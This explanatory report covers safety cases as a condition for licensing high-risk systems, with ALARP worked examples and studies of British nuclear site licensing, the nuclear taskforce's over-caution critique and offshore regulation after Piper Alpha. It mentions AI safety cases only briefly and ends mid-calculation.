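# Safety Cases as a Condition for Licensing High-Risk Systems, Including AI

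## What a safety case is and how a licence can depend on one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator (the organisation that runs or supplies the system, often called the "dutyholder" or "licensee" in British law) prepares the case, and another party decides whether it is good enough. In several industries, that party is a regulator with the power to keep the system out of use. Some version of this arrangement applies to nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and driverless vehicles, and several proposals would extend it to the most capable AI models. The official permission has different names in different laws (licence, permit, consent, acceptance, authorisation), but each is a licence in the broad sense that the system may not operate without it.

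Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by University of York researchers. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, and the use of safety cases has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

### The parts of a case

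The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, tells its inspectors in *Safety cases* (2026) to look for a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. It also puts the burden of proof on the operator, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

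For example, a food factory might want to run a steam vessel, a steel drum that holds steam at up to 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The top claim in its safety case is that the vessel is safe enough to run at that pressure, in this boiler house, with trained staff, until the next internal inspection in five years. Three sub-claims support this claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Argument |
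|---|---|---|
| The shell can hold the working pressure | Design calculation; water-pressure test at 15 bar | A shell that held 15 bar undamaged has a wide margin at 10 |
| Pressure cannot rise far above 10 bar | Bench test in which the relief valve opened at 11 bar; flow calculation | The valve lets steam out faster than the boiler can make it |
| Corrosion will not use up the margin within five years | Wall 12.0 mm thick when new and 11.6 mm after four years; safe minimum 9 mm | At 0.1 mm a year, the wall will still be 11.1 mm thick |

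Suppose an inspector notices that the technician took every thickness reading on the upper half of the drum. Water collects at the bottom, where steel may corrode faster. This gap in the readings is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the case. The third sub-claim may be false even if all the readings are accurate, because the argument depends on the unstated assumption that the upper wall is representative of the whole drum. The factory can resolve the doubt by draining the drum and measuring the bottom. If the steel there is 11.5 mm thick, the defeater no longer applies. If it is 9.3 mm thick, the factory has to repair the vessel or inspect it much sooner.

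A safety case that records doubts and the answers to them deserves more trust than one that lists only favourable facts. ONR expects operators to identify weaknesses in both the design and the case itself, and warns its inspectors about cases that assume safety from the start and explain away difficulties.

The case also produces instructions, which for the factory would include a pressure limit, a yearly valve test and a rule about treating the feedwater. ONR therefore regards the operator as the main user of the case, ahead of the regulator. Feakins and colleagues likewise describe the safety case as a document for the whole life of a system, from the start of development to decommissioning. They call it "paper safety" when people write the case late, to confirm a decision they have already made.

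### Goal-setting and prescriptive rules

A government could regulate a steam vessel without a safety case by requiring a shell at least 12 mm thick, a relief valve of an approved type and an inspection every two years. Such rules are prescriptive because they specify the means of achieving safety. Goal-setting regulation instead specifies the safety result and leaves the operator to choose the means and justify them in a safety case.

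Prescriptive rules are easy to check, and they work well where many operators run similar equipment. But rules are based on what engineers learned from earlier designs, so an operator can comply with all of them and still run a complex plant whose parts fail together in a way no rule-maker foresaw. Buhl and colleagues trace the move away from rules-based assurance to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. After those accidents, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole.

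Another argument for safety cases is that the operator knows the system better than a regulator ever can, because it has the drawings, the maintenance records and the staff who run the plant. The UK government says its safety law rests on the principle that whoever creates a risk is responsible for managing it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, adds that operators who are free to choose how they control a risk can adopt new technology and find cheaper methods.

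One drawback of this arrangement is that the applicant, who knows the most about the system, also gains the most from a favourable decision. Another is that the regulator must judge an argument, where before it could check a measurement. Buhl and colleagues report the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and just as hard to review.

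In practice the two styles mix. British nuclear law keeps some fixed numerical limits, such as those on radiation doses. Regulators also rely on "relevant good practice", meaning controls that they already recognise as sufficient in similar circumstances. HSE expects operators to follow such practice or show that their own measures work at least as well (*ALARP "at a glance"*). For novel systems, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* treats good practice as only a starting point for a fuller demonstration. Regulators therefore have to assess more argument, with fewer precedents to guide them, when the technology is new.

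### How safe is safe enough

British law requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal defined the test in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may stop adding safety measures only after showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE points out that this differs from balancing costs against benefits, because the operator must adopt a measure unless it can rule the measure out. ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should it not do it?

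Most ALARP judgements involve no arithmetic, but a calculation with invented figures shows how the weighting works. Suppose the factory could fit a second, independent relief valve, which would cut the yearly chance of a fatal rupture from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. A rupture would kill four people, and the vessel will run for 25 years.

- Deaths averted: 1/10,000 × 4 × 25 = 0.01
- Benefit, at £2 million for each death averted: 0.01 × £2,000,000 = £20,000
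- Ceiling, with a factor of 10 for gross disproportion: £20,000 × 10 = £200,000

If the valve costs £120,000, six times its benefit, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but under ALARP the factory has to fit it. The factory could decline to build a £500,000 blast wall that averted the same number of deaths, because the wall would cost 25 times its benefit.

The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of risk. If ruptures were three times as likely as the factory believed, the benefit would rise to £60,000 and the ceiling to £600,000, and the factory would have to build the wall after all. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* notes that some inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more, and does not regard a narrow result as a compelling reason to leave a measure out. Its worked example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340.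 At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years, the benefit of removing the risk entirely comes to £9,283 at 2003 values, and a factor of 10 gives a ceiling of about £93,000. The sum is small, despite the 20 deaths, only because the estimated frequency is so low.

HSE does not let an operator use such calculations to justify an intolerable risk or avoid good practice, and it does not accept them on their own as an ALARP demonstration. ONR holds operators to the same standard whether or not they can afford the measure. If a measure shifts risk onto other people, as a blast wall might onto those in a neighbouring workshop, HSE's guidance in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the operator to deduct the added risk from the benefit.

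The factor of 10 has no statutory basis. HSE accepts factors from just above 1 upwards, with larger ones for greater risks, and leaves the operator to justify its choice. The gross disproportion test is also disputed. Nail (2025), a lawyer, notes that gross disproportion was called an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute in a 2011 judgment in the UK's highest court. The UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce addressed the issue in the recommendations of its 2025 final report. ONR's guidance still applies the test.

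### The steps of a permission

A regulator's power to require a safety case comes from statute. Regulations under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* may forbid an activity except under a licence, and may allow the licence to carry conditions and to be varied or revoked. Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* set out the full procedure, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation follows a similar one for nuclear sites.

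The operator first submits the case. Offshore operators must do this at least six months before production starts, unless the regulator allows less time. The case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and chosen suitable controls, and that its management system can keep those controls working. ONR, the nuclear regulator, often talks to the operator before submission, but in *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) it warns inspectors against commenting on drafts, partly to protect their independence. It wants the version that the operator's senior safety committee has already approved.

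The regulator then assesses the case by checking a sample of the evidence. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) describes choosing that sample according to risk, with more attention to novel designs, thin safety margins and heavy reliance on human performance. Specialists read parts of the case, and inspectors may visit to see whether the operator is ready. When the regulator accepts a case, it has therefore scrutinised the most worrying parts but is relying on the operator's word for much of the remaining detail.

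After an operator submits a safety case, the 2015 regulations require it to supply any further information the regulator needs before accepting the case, and to make any necessary changes. This stage gives the regulator much of its practical influence, because an operator under time pressure will often prefer to change a design than to argue about it.

The regulator then accepts or refuses the safety case. An offshore operator may not start production until the regulator has explicitly accepted it. ONR first challenges a proposed decision internally. For exceptional decisions, colleagues give their views in writing and may not confer until all have replied, to guard against groupthink.

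Acceptance usually comes with conditions. ONR can set hold points, stages in a project that the operator may not pass without ONR's permission. The case itself is also binding. Offshore, an operator that departs from the safety procedures in its accepted case commits an offence, unless following them would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise the case.

After start-up, an offshore operator must still send the regulator any revision that materially changes the safety case, normally three months ahead, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years; for nuclear sites, the usual interval is ten years.

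The offshore regulator can order an operator, with reasons, to revise its safety case. If the regulator rejects the revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. The regulator can also prohibit operation outright if it judges the measures against a major accident insufficient.

### Accepting a case, receiving it and auditing the operator

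Regulators can handle a safety case in ways that look alike from outside but give very different assurance. A regulator that accepts a case has judged its content and could have rejected it. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* lists acceptance of a safety case as a form of permission, alongside consents and licences. The work cannot begin or continue without that permission.

A regulator that only receives a safety case has not judged whether its argument is convincing. ONR's procedures distinguish between receiving a case and judging it. ONR can issue an "agreement" after assessing the operator's justification, or it can take a submission "for information only", in which case it plans no formal action and the operator may go ahead under its own arrangements. The second option is a sensible use of inspectors' time for minor work. But an operator could truthfully say it had "submitted a safety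 case to the regulator" under either procedure, and only an agreement tells the public that anyone outside the company found the argument convincing.

An auditor examines the organisation, checking whether the operator has competent people and controls modifications, and whether staff follow the procedures that the case relies on. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on safety documentation takes this approach, directing inspectors to the operator's arrangements. An audit can reveal that nobody at the plant uses a well-written case, but it cannot establish that a particular argument is sound. A well-run factory could still have measured the wrong half of its steam vessel. ONR often combines assessment with inspection, and relies on inspection alone mainly for familiar work without novel or high-consequence features.

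### Five questions about reliance

Accident statistics do not establish how much to trust a safety case. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that such evidence is hard to produce because of the nature of the risks. The argument for relying on a safety case therefore has to be based on how a particular regime works, and it depends on the answers to five questions.

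1. **Is the tolerable risk defined?** "Safe enough" can stretch to fit any result unless someone fixes the standard before the evidence arrives. ALARP supplies a test that leaves room for judgement. A numerical limit leaves less, such as the one that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration for an AI system: a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
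2. **Would the evidence have looked different if the system were unsafe?** The readings from the top of the steam vessel would have been the same whether or not the bottom had rusted through, so they could not support a claim about the whole shell.
3. **Can a competent and independent assessor refuse?** For the independent checkers whom operators must appoint under the 2015 regulations, independence rules out examining anything for which they bear, or have borne, responsibility. Competence matters as much, because an assessor who cannot follow the argument has no grounds on which to reject it.
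4. **Does the case stay true as the system changes?** Equipment ages, staff leave and engineers make alterations that look harmless one at a time. ONR lists neglect of the combined effect of many modifications among the common faults of poor cases.
5. **Do failures in service lead to correction?** A relief valve that sticks during a routine test is evidence against the factory's second sub-claim. The operator can replace the valve and carry on, or it can also ask why the case said that this would not happen, revise it and tell the regulator.

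## Nuclear site licences in Britain

Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor in Britain without a licence from ONR, the nuclear regulator. The Act also requires a licence for fuel factories, reprocessing plants and bulk stores of radioactive material. ONR issues each licence for the full life of the facility, with the same 36 standard conditions. Breaking a condition is an offence, according to HSE's *Nuclear site licence conditions*, a guide from when HSE, not ONR, attached the conditions.

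### What the conditions require

Most of the 36 conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) require the operator to make and follow "adequate arrangements" for some activity. Few specify equipment or methods. The conditions in this table connect the safety case most closely to how the plant is run.

| Condition | What the operator must do | What ONR can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14: safety documentation | Have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning | Demand copies; require its approval for the arrangements |
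| 15: periodic review | Review and reassess its safety cases systematically | Direct a review, choosing the subject and the deadline |
| 19 and 21: construction and commissioning | Divide the work into stages where appropriate and justify its safety | Forbid the next stage without its consent |
| 22: modification of existing plant | Classify changes by safety significance and justify them | Forbid the next stage without its consent; halt the change |
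| 23: operating rules | Produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, derive limits from it and obey them | Require its approval for the limits and for any alteration |
| 30 and 31: shutdown | Shut plant down when scheduled maintenance requires it | Forbid a restart without its consent; order a shutdown |

Condition 23 requires the operator to use the safety case to set limits that control room staff must follow. For example, if the analysis shows that the fuel would survive a pump failure only when the reactor is running below a certain power, staying below that power becomes an operating rule. Condition 24 requires written instructions that put the rule into practice, and condition 28 requires a schedule of tests and maintenance for the equipment on which the safety case relies. If a test suggests that the plant may be unsafe, the person in charge must tell the operator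 at once, and the operator must investigate.

The conditions count repairs, replacements and changes to the safety case as modifications. Condition 36 similarly covers organisational changes. An operator that wants to cut staff or merge departments must classify the change by its effect on safety, and ONR can halt the reorganisation.

Many of ONR's powers take effect only when it chooses to use them. An operator needs ONR's consent to move from one stage of a modification to the next only "where ONR so specifies". Otherwise, the operator assesses the safety case under its own arrangements. Offshore, by contrast, production cannot start until the regulator has accepted the whole safety case. The nuclear regime therefore depends heavily on the operator's internal checks. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of the operator's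 business, and the committee cannot meet without an independent member. The operator must send ONR a full record within 14 days of each meeting and must tell ONR if it intends to reject the committee's advice.

### What the case must show

ONR's inspectors use its Safety Assessment Principles to help judge safety cases. The current version is *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), revised in 2020. In 2026, ONR consulted on a replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The principles are mostly guidance, and an operator may take a different approach if it can show that it is equally safe.

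The safety case starts with fault analysis, in which the operator identifies what could go wrong, including equipment failures, human errors and hazards such as fires and earthquakes. It then analyses these faults in two ways. Design basis analysis checks, using cautious assumptions, that the plant's protection can handle each fault the plant must be able to withstand. Probabilistic safety analysis uses best estimates to calculate how often different chains of failures would occur and how much harm they would do. The operator adds these results together to find the total risk and which failures contribute most to it.

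The operator must also show defence in depth, which means several independent barriers between a fault and a release of radioactivity. ONR distinguishes five levels: sound design to prevent faults, alarms and control systems to catch the deviations that still occur, safety systems to stop a fault from becoming an accident, measures to limit a severe accident, and emergency teams to protect people if radioactivity escapes.

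The independence of safety barriers matters more than their number. If two cooling systems each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands. If they share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 demands, they will fail together at least that often. Assessors therefore look for shared cables, software and maintenance errors.

The operator must support each barrier with engineering evidence. ONR expects cautious design, good safety margins and high-quality construction, and it prefers removing a hazard to controlling it. If an accident could cause a large or early release, the operator must show either that it is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that specific safety measures make it extremely unlikely. A low calculated frequency is not sufficient evidence for such accidents.

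ONR wants operators to acknowledge uncertainty in the safety case and compensate for it with caution. Its 2026 draft also suggests checking whether the layers of caution add up to an unreasonable total. Under the draft, operators should tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis.

### The numerical levels

ONR draws on HSE's general framework for risk, which has two boundaries. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for either. ONR has turned these boundaries into nine pairs of figures. It calls the upper figure in each pair the basic safety level and the lower one the basic safety objective. Some pairs concern accidents, and others concern radiation doses in normal operation, in millisieverts (mSv).

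| Measure | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death from accidents, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |
| Normal dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv a year (legal limit) | 1 mSv a year |
| Normal dose to a person off the site | 1 mSv a year (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv a year |

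ONR expects every installation to meet the basic safety levels. An old plant that fails to meet them may keep operating only if its operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant down. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements when the risk is below the basic safety objective, but the operator's ALARP duty still applies.

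The basic safety level and the objective also affect how much an operator must spend. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the final report of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a plant at the basic safety level must usually adopt a safety measure unless its cost exceeds ten times its benefit. At the objective the multiple falls to one, so a measure that costs five times its benefit is required only at the basic safety level.

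The dose figures come from a simple model in which the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Each millisievert adds 0.005 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk.

- Worker limit: 20 mSv × 0.005% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000
- Public objective: 0.0001% (1 in a million) ÷ 0.005% per mSv = 0.02 mSv

The worker limit thus matches the boundary of unacceptable risk, and the public objective matches the boundary of broadly acceptable risk. But the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, 135 times the public objective, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One transatlantic flight delivers about four times the objective.

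### From licence to operation

ONR often grants a site licence well before the reactor's safety case is finished. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the applicant must show that it has a capable organisation, adequate arrangements for complying with the licence and a suitable site. It needs a pre-construction safety report only when it wants to begin work that affects nuclear safety, typically pouring the first structural concrete for the reactor buildings. A new licence therefore means that ONR has accepted the operator and the site, while it assesses the plant in stages.

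One of those stages at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset, was installing the first reactor pressure vessel, which is made of steel and holds the reactor core. ONR gave permission in 2024–25, the first such permission in Britain in 30 years, according to its *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025).

Condition 19 of the site licence governs construction. The operator submits a justification for each stage, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assigns specialists in fields such as earthquake analysis, reactor physics and digital control systems to examine it. If the stage is a hold point, the operator cannot proceed until ONR consents in writing, so ONR can stop the work without proving that the next stage would be dangerous. ONR can also withdraw or revise its consent later.

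The finished plant then goes through commissioning tests. Condition 21 requires the operator to consider, before normal operation begins, the test results and a safety case that takes account of every modification since construction began. ONR can demand this safety case and forbid operation until it consents. ONR recovers the cost of its work from applicants and licensees, so in a long dispute an operator pays for both its own staff's time and ONR's.

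### A dispute over a fuel pool

ONR's inspectors can press a reactor's designer hard, as they did with Hitachi-GE over the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Hitachi-GE submitted the reactor for generic design assessment, a voluntary process in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine a design before anyone seeks permission to build it at a particular site.

The spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is normal for boiling water reactors, and the company argued from international experience that this arrangement met the ALARP test. Some inspectors disagreed and, according to Fingleton, cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, a British plant of a different type, as relevant good practice. They suggested a second lifting system, ramps or a major redesign of the building. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 m long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument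 had taken significant time and money.

Fingleton considers the inspectors' alternatives grossly disproportionate and reports that some would have increased the risk. He does not give ONR's reasons, and he withheld the evidence behind his case studies so that people would speak openly. Even so, the outcome shows how goal-setting regulation differs from prescriptive rules. The inspectors had treated one plant's practice as a requirement for another, as a prescriptive rule would, but the company successfully argued for its own design.

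Hitachi-GE did change the same design on another point, adding high-efficiency filters to ventilation systems in the radioactive waste and fuel-handling areas. Fingleton calls the change expensive and says it reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters reduced a person's yearly risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million.

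### The charge of over-caution

The prime minister set up the taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and at lower cost without compromising safety. In its November 2025 report, the taskforce praised the industry's safety record but concluded that the regime pushes risks far below the level the law requires.

Incentives mostly explain this. An operator that challenges an inspector expects delay and a damaged relationship, so adding a filter or another volume of analysis seems preferable. Many operators also face little competition and have little reason to economise. Inspectors and designers may then treat the latest plant's features as good practice for the next one, and standards rise even when the risk has not. One operator told the taskforce that it had decided against modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator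 would object, although the regulator said nobody had asked. Modular manufacturing could have saved substantial time and money.

Fingleton also reports that the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility, and saved about £94 million and nine months. The rules evidently allowed a cheaper solution, but an operator needed confidence to pursue it.

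The basic safety objectives attract particular criticism. They are meant to help inspectors decide when to stop, but Fingleton found that both sides treated them as targets. In 2006 the regulator lowered some of the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk from radiation had barely changed. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, the design under construction at Hinkley Point C, supports Fingleton's finding. It compares the reactor's calculated risks with the objectives and cites HSE guidance that meeting them can be important support for an ALARP demonstration. Such guidance may have given operators good reason to treat the objectives as targets.

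Over-caution can also make a safety case less reliable. According to the taskforce, cases have become so long and technical that people can no longer pick out what matters. Operators and some regulators pay consultants to write and assess them, which weakens direct scrutiny. This criticism is stronger than the one about cost. Fingleton also blames government indecision and poor commercial incentives for the price of British reactors, and his examples cannot show how much of that price is due to safety cases.

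The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) softens two of them. The taskforce wanted ministers to direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless it had strong reasons not to. The government instead asked an expert panel to clarify the terms and left ONR to apply the panel's advice, and it may take further action if that fails. The taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test, but the government plans to define gross disproportion in legislation instead. It is not changing the legal dose limits or the radiation model.

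The government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further economic growth, climate goals and national security. This could correct an imbalance, since a regulator takes the blame for an accident but gets no credit when a power station opens on time. But it would also give ONR a reason to grant consent, when ONR must be able to refuse it. The taskforce itself insisted that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions.

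The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had seen significant progress by the end of September 2026, as Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*. Some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late.

ONR has accepted much of the criticism. S&P Global reported that its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, said simpler safety cases would require "a mindset shift by regulators and industry". In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), ONR describes its new role as interim lead regulator, coordinating the bodies that oversee nuclear projects. ONR also clarifies in a new policy that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

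ONR's 2026 draft guidance renames the basic safety objective the "regulatory focus level" and warns against treating it as a target. It says inspectors should not seek improvements when risk is below this level and the estimate is credible. The boundaries for individual risk of death from accidents remain 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The new name may not change much by itself, because operators must still reduce risk below the focus level where that is reasonably practicable. Operators will need to see that inspectors do stop seeking improvements below that level. The government expects ONR to publish the revised guidance in December 2026.

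### Why these cases can be checked

Much of a nuclear safety case rests on well-understood physics. Engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor heats up when a pump stops and check the result against a test. An assessor who doubts a figure can ask for the method, repeat the calculation or change an assumption.

Operating experience provides another check. Operators must keep records of operation, inspection and maintenance, normally for 30 years, and pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to count the failures. Severe accidents are too rare to count in this way. A thousand reactor-years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000 a year, far higher than 1 in a million. The lowest accident rates in a safety case therefore depend on a model of how common failures combine, and the main danger is that the analysts have missed a combination.

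Checking the model takes expertise. ONR employs specialists who can challenge an operator's calculations. Regulators of newer technologies such as AI may find that expertise hard to match. Even in nuclear power, Fingleton found shortages of experienced people among both regulators and operators, and linked them to excessive caution. An assessor who cannot tell which uncertainties matter is likely to ask for more margin everywhere.

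Reactors also change slowly enough for operators to keep their safety cases up to date. The main threat to an old safety case is the ageing of the reactor, which operators can measure and partly predict. EDF is extending the lives of its remaining gas-cooled reactors, at Heysham 1 and Hartlepool until March 2028 and at Heysham 2 and Torness until March 2030. *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry reports regulator* (2025) describes ONR as taking an "enabling" approach while addressing the effects of ageing. In the 2026 draft, ONR warns inspectors to be wary when an operator has justified a period of higher risk partly by its short duration but keeps extending it because the work needed to bring the risk back down is unfinished.

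## Offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether safety cases reduce risk. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry provides more evidence because it adopted safety cases all at once, after a single disaster, and its platforms leak often enough for trends to appear in the data.

### The disaster and the inquiry

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 men. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces the first explosion to a failure of the permit-to-work system, which is meant to keep equipment out of use during maintenance. Communication broke down between shifts, and workers started equipment before its maintenance was finished, causing gas to escape and explode.

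The explosion disabled the fire-control systems. Two other platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fire. Piper Alpha's manager took no initiative to save lives.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His 1990 report criticised the operator, Occidental Petroleum, for being unprepared for a major emergency and for often ignoring its own safety procedures. He also criticised the regulator, a division of the Department of Energy, whose inspections he called "superficial to the point of being of little use".

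The old rules developed from the petroleum licence, which gives a company the right to search for and extract oil and gas. In 1964, the government copied the terms of offshore licences from onshore rules of the 1930s. Licensees had to obey the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an industry code. If they ignored it, his only sanction was to revoke the licence, which was too severe for most failings. He also had no authority over subcontractors, because they were not parties to the licence.

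After BP's Sea Gem rig sank in 1965, killing 13 people, Parliament provided for detailed safety regulations, which officials did not finish until 1980. The rules on well control came last, when some of the largest North Sea fields were already in production.

Cullen concluded that such rules had encouraged operators to aim for compliance rather than study the hazards of their own platforms. The rules also dealt poorly with accidents in which several components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. He made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had both awarded petroleum licences and regulated safety.

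### What the 1992 regulations required

The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* took effect in May 1993 and required a safety case for every fixed platform and mobile rig in British waters. The case had to show much the same things as one under the 2015 regulations. Existing installations could keep running until 30 November 1995 while HSE assessed their cases. After that, operating without an accepted case was an offence.

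HSE's acceptance of a safety case is separate from the petroleum licence. The licence gives a company rights over the oil and gas in an area, while acceptance allows a particular platform or rig to operate. HSE can therefore stop a platform from operating without cancelling the licence.

Since 2015, the law has required the safety regulator to tell the licensing authority if it finds that an operator can no longer meet its safety duties. The licensing authority must then end the operator's appointment. HSE's 2020 review of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* records one such termination.

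The government has revised the regime several times.

| Year | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Independent verification replaced certificates of fitness for equipment | HSE doubted that the certificates justified enough about the hardware |
| 2005 | One safety case for an installation's whole life, with a thorough review every five years, replaced resubmission every three years | Resubmission was bureaucratic and achieved less each time |
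| 2015 | New duties on environmental risk, company-wide accident prevention policy and confidential reporting of safety concerns | A European directive followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 |
| 2026 | Carbon storage and offshore hydrogen projects came under the same treatment as oil and gas | These new industries also have major hazards |

The last change took effect in April 2026. The law firm Burness Paull says in its briefing *New 2026 CCUS and hydrogen rules for offshore* that companies in these industries should now expect closer scrutiny of their safety cases.

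Independent verifiers can examine equipment, such as a shutdown valve, that HSE's assessors only read about. Each operator must have a scheme that sets out how and how often verifiers will examine and test safety-critical equipment. The scheme must also provide for recording the verifiers' findings, the repairs they recommend and the operator's response.

In practice, verification can become another paperwork check. HSE (2025) found that verifiers often confirmed only that the operator had carried out its own checks, not that the equipment was in good condition. Some operators had not told verifiers about critical defects. HSE also found operators failing to comply with their safety cases, particularly late in a platform's life.

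### A first round without refusals

HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1995 deadline and refused none, according to *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Baily, an HSE inspector, adds that HSE accepted many of them only after the operator committed to a major programme of improvements.

Such a record could mean that HSE bargained well or that it let everyone through. Either way, the procedure made refusals unlikely. When assessors had a concern, they usually discussed it with the operator and then, if necessary, sent a formal "issue note". The most serious notes described problems that the operator had to resolve before HSE could accept the case. HSE also promised to give the operator a chance to respond before rejecting any case.

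HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that, by the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 13 notes of the most serious kind and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance of a safety case. The resulting changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another brought safety upgrades forward by up to a year. The owner of a drilling rig could not show that the risk to its crew was tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

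That withdrawal was effectively a refusal, and it is the best evidence that HSE had real power. The prospect of assessment probably also led operators to make improvements before submitting anything. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but could not measure it.

Other evidence is less favourable. In the sample of cases that HSE analysed, only about 10% of issue notes led to tangible safety improvements. Operators answered the rest by clarifying the safety case or supplying more information. HSE also faced a deadline. It had accepted 89 cases by the end of March 1995, so it must have accepted about 136 in the last eight months. Refusing a case then could have forced a producing platform to shut down.

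Baily acknowledges that operators had too little time to finish all the improvements needed to reach ALARP. HSE therefore accepted many safety cases based on improvement programmes that were still under way. Some of these programmes included further safety analysis as well as new equipment, so HSE gave those operators permission before they had completed their safety argument.

Acceptance on these terms works only if inspectors make operators keep their promises. By 1996, oil companies were cutting costs and reviewing whether some promised measures were still the best way to reduce risk. Baily warned that practice offshore could easily drift from the accepted case. Project teams and consultants onshore had written most of the cases, and offshore workers found them hard to relate to their daily jobs. HSE had already used its enforcement powers to make one operator keep a commitment to pass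 on essential hazard information.

The record looks more like bargaining than automatic approval, since operators spent money and one rig left the market. But HSE's bargaining power depended on operators believing that it would close a large producing platform over an unconvincing safety case, and it never had to show that it would.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Baily also reported that the safety case regime had reduced average individual risk by about 70%. In the evaluation he used as his source, HSE had only predicted that expected deaths on 13 installations would fall by about 70% once operators had finished their planned work. HSE also warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the fall.

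HSE based the estimate on calculations by the operators' own staff and contractors. It selected 13 safety cases that contained enough figures to compare risk before and after the planned work. It then estimated expected deaths from the individual risk on each installation and the size of its workforce, including people on leave ashore. For example, one platform that started up in 1978 had 155 people on board at a time and 310 including those on leave.

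- Before the work: 310 × 3.9/1,000 = 1.2 deaths a year
- After the work: 310 × 0.83/1,000 = 0.26 deaths a year

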